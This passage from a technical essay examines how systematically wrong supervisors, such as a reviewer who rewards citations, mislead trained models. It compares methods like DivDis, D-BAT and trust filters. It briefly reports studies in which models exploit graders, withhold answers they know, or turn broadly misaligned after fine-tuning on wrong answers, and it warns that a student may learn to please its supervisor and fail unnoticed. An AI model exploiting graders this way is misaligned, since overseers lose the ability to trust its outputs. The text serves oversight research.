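### What the supervisor must supply

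| Method | What the supervisor must supply | What follows from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that flip the label | A change to the core feature | Edits to the spurious feature make the core feature look irrelevant |
| Edits that keep the label | An irrelevant property and a way to change it | If the property matters, the model learns to ignore real evidence |
| IRM and its successors | Environments, and labels whose errors neither follow the spurious feature nor vary between environments | The model may keep the spurious feature and drop the core one |
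| Group DRO and balancing | The spurious feature's value in each example, and correct labels in the small groups | Wrong labels get extra weight, or leave the small groups empty |
| Groups from a first model's mistakes | Correct labels on the exceptions | Wrong labels get extra weight, or the exceptions disappear |
| Penalties on explanations | Marks on the irrelevant parts of each input | The penalty suppresses core features |
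| Removal of concept directions | Recognition of an unwanted concept | The model loses a useful concept or keeps the spurious one |
| Consistency training | An addition that should not change the answer, and a sound answer without it | The model ignores relevant information or repeats its own mistake |

Several of these are judgements about whether a property matters, which can be much easier than judging an answer. Someone who cannot check a proof may still know that its typeface is irrelevant. But each such judgement affects every answer, so if it is wrong, more data will not average out the error.

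### Systematic and random errors

A different supervisor might understand correctness but mislabel a random 20% of the thousand answers. This supervisor's labels would match correctness 80% of the time and sourcing 77%. Once a model knows whether an answer is correct, sourcing doesn't help it predict the label, so a student that can recognize correctness will learn to rely on it, given enough labels. The reviewer teaches the wrong rule despite being more accurate, at 95%.

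*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified student. Only the part of a supervisor's errors that the student can reproduce affects the result, and a developer who ignores this when weighting several supervisors can choose a weighting that performs arbitrarily worse than the best one.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates the same problem in medical research, with annotators that read patients' notes. One annotator misses 25% of the true cases among treated patients but only 1% among untreated ones. If 40% of each group had the condition, this annotator would record it in 30% of treated patients and 39.6% of untreated ones, and the treatment would appear to work. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random would record 43% in both groups.

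A capable student can sometimes correct its supervisor. Lang and colleagues extend their neighbourhood argument to this case, but the argument requires mislabelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours of the same true class. In the toy model, a correct unsourced answer has no such neighbours, because the reviewer has called every unsourced answer "bad". The student can therefore copy the mistake without penalty. More data would not help either. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a systematically wrong teacher can keep the error however much data it has.

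Reinforcement learning can turn a supervisor's tendency into a fixed rule. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studies models trained with a language model as the judge. When the judge underrated a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model withheld such answers even though it had the knowledge to give them. Using several judges did not remove the biases they shared. Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers worked as well as using an answer key, and did not pass on the judge's biases.

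That is encouraging, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a model's agreement with itself can also reinforce its mistakes. It also reports that a grader who systematically rejects good answers tends to slow learning, while one who approves bad answers in an exploitable pattern can halt progress or cause a collapse. The reviewer's rule is very easy to exploit because a model can add citations to anything.

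Wrong labels may do further harm when the model being trained already knows the right answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers with five degrees of wrongness. Models trained on mildly wrong mathematics answers gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with over 60% for models trained on the most wrong answers. The fine-tuned models stated wrong answers but still gave the true ones higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The more strongly the original model had disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. The worst datasets were full of nonsensical solutions, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a reviewer who is right 95% of the time.

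The closest test of weak supervision under spurious correlations is more hopeful. In Liu and colleagues' cows-and-camels theory, a weak teacher learns from data with a minority-group share of η_ℓ, then labels new data with a minority share of η_u to train the student. The student's gain over its teacher tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. If the teacher's data has a 5% minority share, this squared gap is 81 times as large when the student's share is 50% as when it is 10%. Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. Surprisingly, when the teacher had learned from skewed data, balancing the student's data reduced the student's gain.

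Their remedy needs no group labels. It selects the examples on which the student is most confident and retrains on them, using the same kind of loss that Learning from Failure uses for its first network. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset.

The researchers could measure these gains because they had true labels, which a supervisor of hard questions lacks. The theory also assumes that the teacher makes errors because it has too little data. No amount of data would correct the reviewer, and a student that had learned the reviewer's rule would be most confident where the sourcing was clearest.

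### Choosing between models that disagree

A weak supervisor might do better at choosing between finished models than at labelling answers. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that produces the candidates. It gives one network several "heads", which are separate final layers that each make their own prediction, and minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

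The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on unlabelled data, which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues minimize mutual information rather than reward opposite predictions, because a head that always contradicts another would still be using the same feature. The last term keeps pᵢ, the proportions of labels that each head predicts, close to an expected value p, so that no head gives every input the same label.

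A supervisor then labels the few inputs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that agrees most with those labels. On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training data, DivDis with two heads and 16 labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary models. On tissue images from a new hospital, it scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%.

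D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate models one after another. The first uses ERM. The second fits the same labels, but pays an added penalty on each unlabelled input:

−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities of "good". If both are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model switches to 0.1, it falls to 0.20.

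On coloured digits whose colour and shape matched perfectly, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second model finds the other feature, but their proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features occur in new combinations.

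Results also depend on how often the spurious rule holds in the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT works best when the rule is always wrong there, and DivDis when it is right half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best pretrained model instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two candidates didn't help. They also prove that, for N test inputs, 2N − 1 models can each disagree with every other on at least half of the inputs without any of them beating chance. In reporting their measured results, they assume that someone always picks the best candidate.

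With the reviewer's labels, a head that predicts correctness disagrees with 5% of the training labels, so its average loss is at least 0.20, while a head that relies on whether an answer cites sources can reach zero. But if half the harder answers cite sources, two heads that both rely on citations have a mutual information of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With each pair of heads counted once, having one head learn correctness lowers the total loss if λ₁ is above about 0.29. The candidates may therefore include a head that predicts correctness, even though all the labels came from the wrong rule.

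The reviewer would then reject the better head. The heads disagree exactly on the inputs where sourcing and correctness differ, and the reviewer mislabels all of these. A supervisor who was right on 60% of these inputs, with independent errors, would choose the better head 79% of the time from 16 labels and about 98% of the time from 101. If the supervisor were right on less than 50% of them, adding labels would make choosing the worse head more likely.

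A supervisor can also choose between candidates without labelling. Lee and colleagues also looked at heatmaps of the image regions each head used, and a single image was enough to tell which head relied on the digit and which on the vehicle. Similarly, a supervisor who can't check any particular answer could still decide whether a grader should follow citations or reasoning. This is easier than labelling only if a person can understand what separates the candidates. If two graders respond to different subtleties in a proof, choosing between them may take as much expertise as marking the proof.

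### Judging one proposed edit

In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a supervisor judges whether a small edit changed the true class. For the running example, the developer could ask a narrower question, whether two answers make the same claims, which can be judged without knowing if either answer is correct. Each "yes" about an added or deleted citation supplies one of the twins that rescued the reviewer's labels above.

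The comparison becomes hard again when the edit changes the content. If it replaces one step of a derivation, the supervisor has to know whether the new step is equivalent to the old one, which may be what made the answer hard to label. If the label is supposed to reward verifiable answers, deleting a citation can also remove evidence that a reader needs.

A plausible edit can mislead the judge as well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends that judges commit to their own answer before using a proposed one, but a supervisor who cannot answer the question cannot do this.

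### Reliable labels on easier questions

The supervisor may be able to label easy questions reliably and leave the hard ones unlabeled. Anchor invariance regularization did this with easily graded versions of the same tasks. In the running example, 100 easy answers, 25 in each of the four groups, would be enough to show that correctness matches every label while sourcing matches only half. The supervisor doesn't need to suspect citations if the easy answers include enough well-sourced mistakes and unsourced correct answers.

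In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use reliable labels to filter unreliable ones. They train a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer is right, then train the student only on the highest-scoring answers. In one experiment, the weak model was right 43.1% of the time. The student, OLMo2-13B, averaged 73.8% on five multiple-choice tests before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with filtered weak labels and 81.2% with true labels. They had trained the filter on a different multiple-choice test. It worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles.

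Even a perfect filter would not solve the reviewer's case. Removing the 50 wrong labels leaves 950 answers in which sourcing and correctness always agree, so training the student on them does not favor correctness over sourcing. The filter would have to correct those labels instead of discarding them.

Some evidence suggests that what is learned about the truth from easy questions can carry over to hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies language models that make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes trained on easy, reliable examples with the name "Alice" still recovered much of the truth about hard questions with the name "Bob", which the models answered incorrectly.

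In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer, and methods that use no labels, when another feature was more prominent than truth. The language model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

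Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except one kind of ensemble followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The models were only pretrained and could not reason before answering, so current assistants might follow the instruction better. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped in some tests, but not reliably.

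Training on easy questions also has a limit that better transfer cannot remove. On questions the supervisor can check, "correct" and "the supervisor would judge it correct" receive the same labels, so a student could learn either property and fit them all. The two properties give different answers only on the hard questions. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures there may go unnoticed, because nobody has the labels that would expose them.
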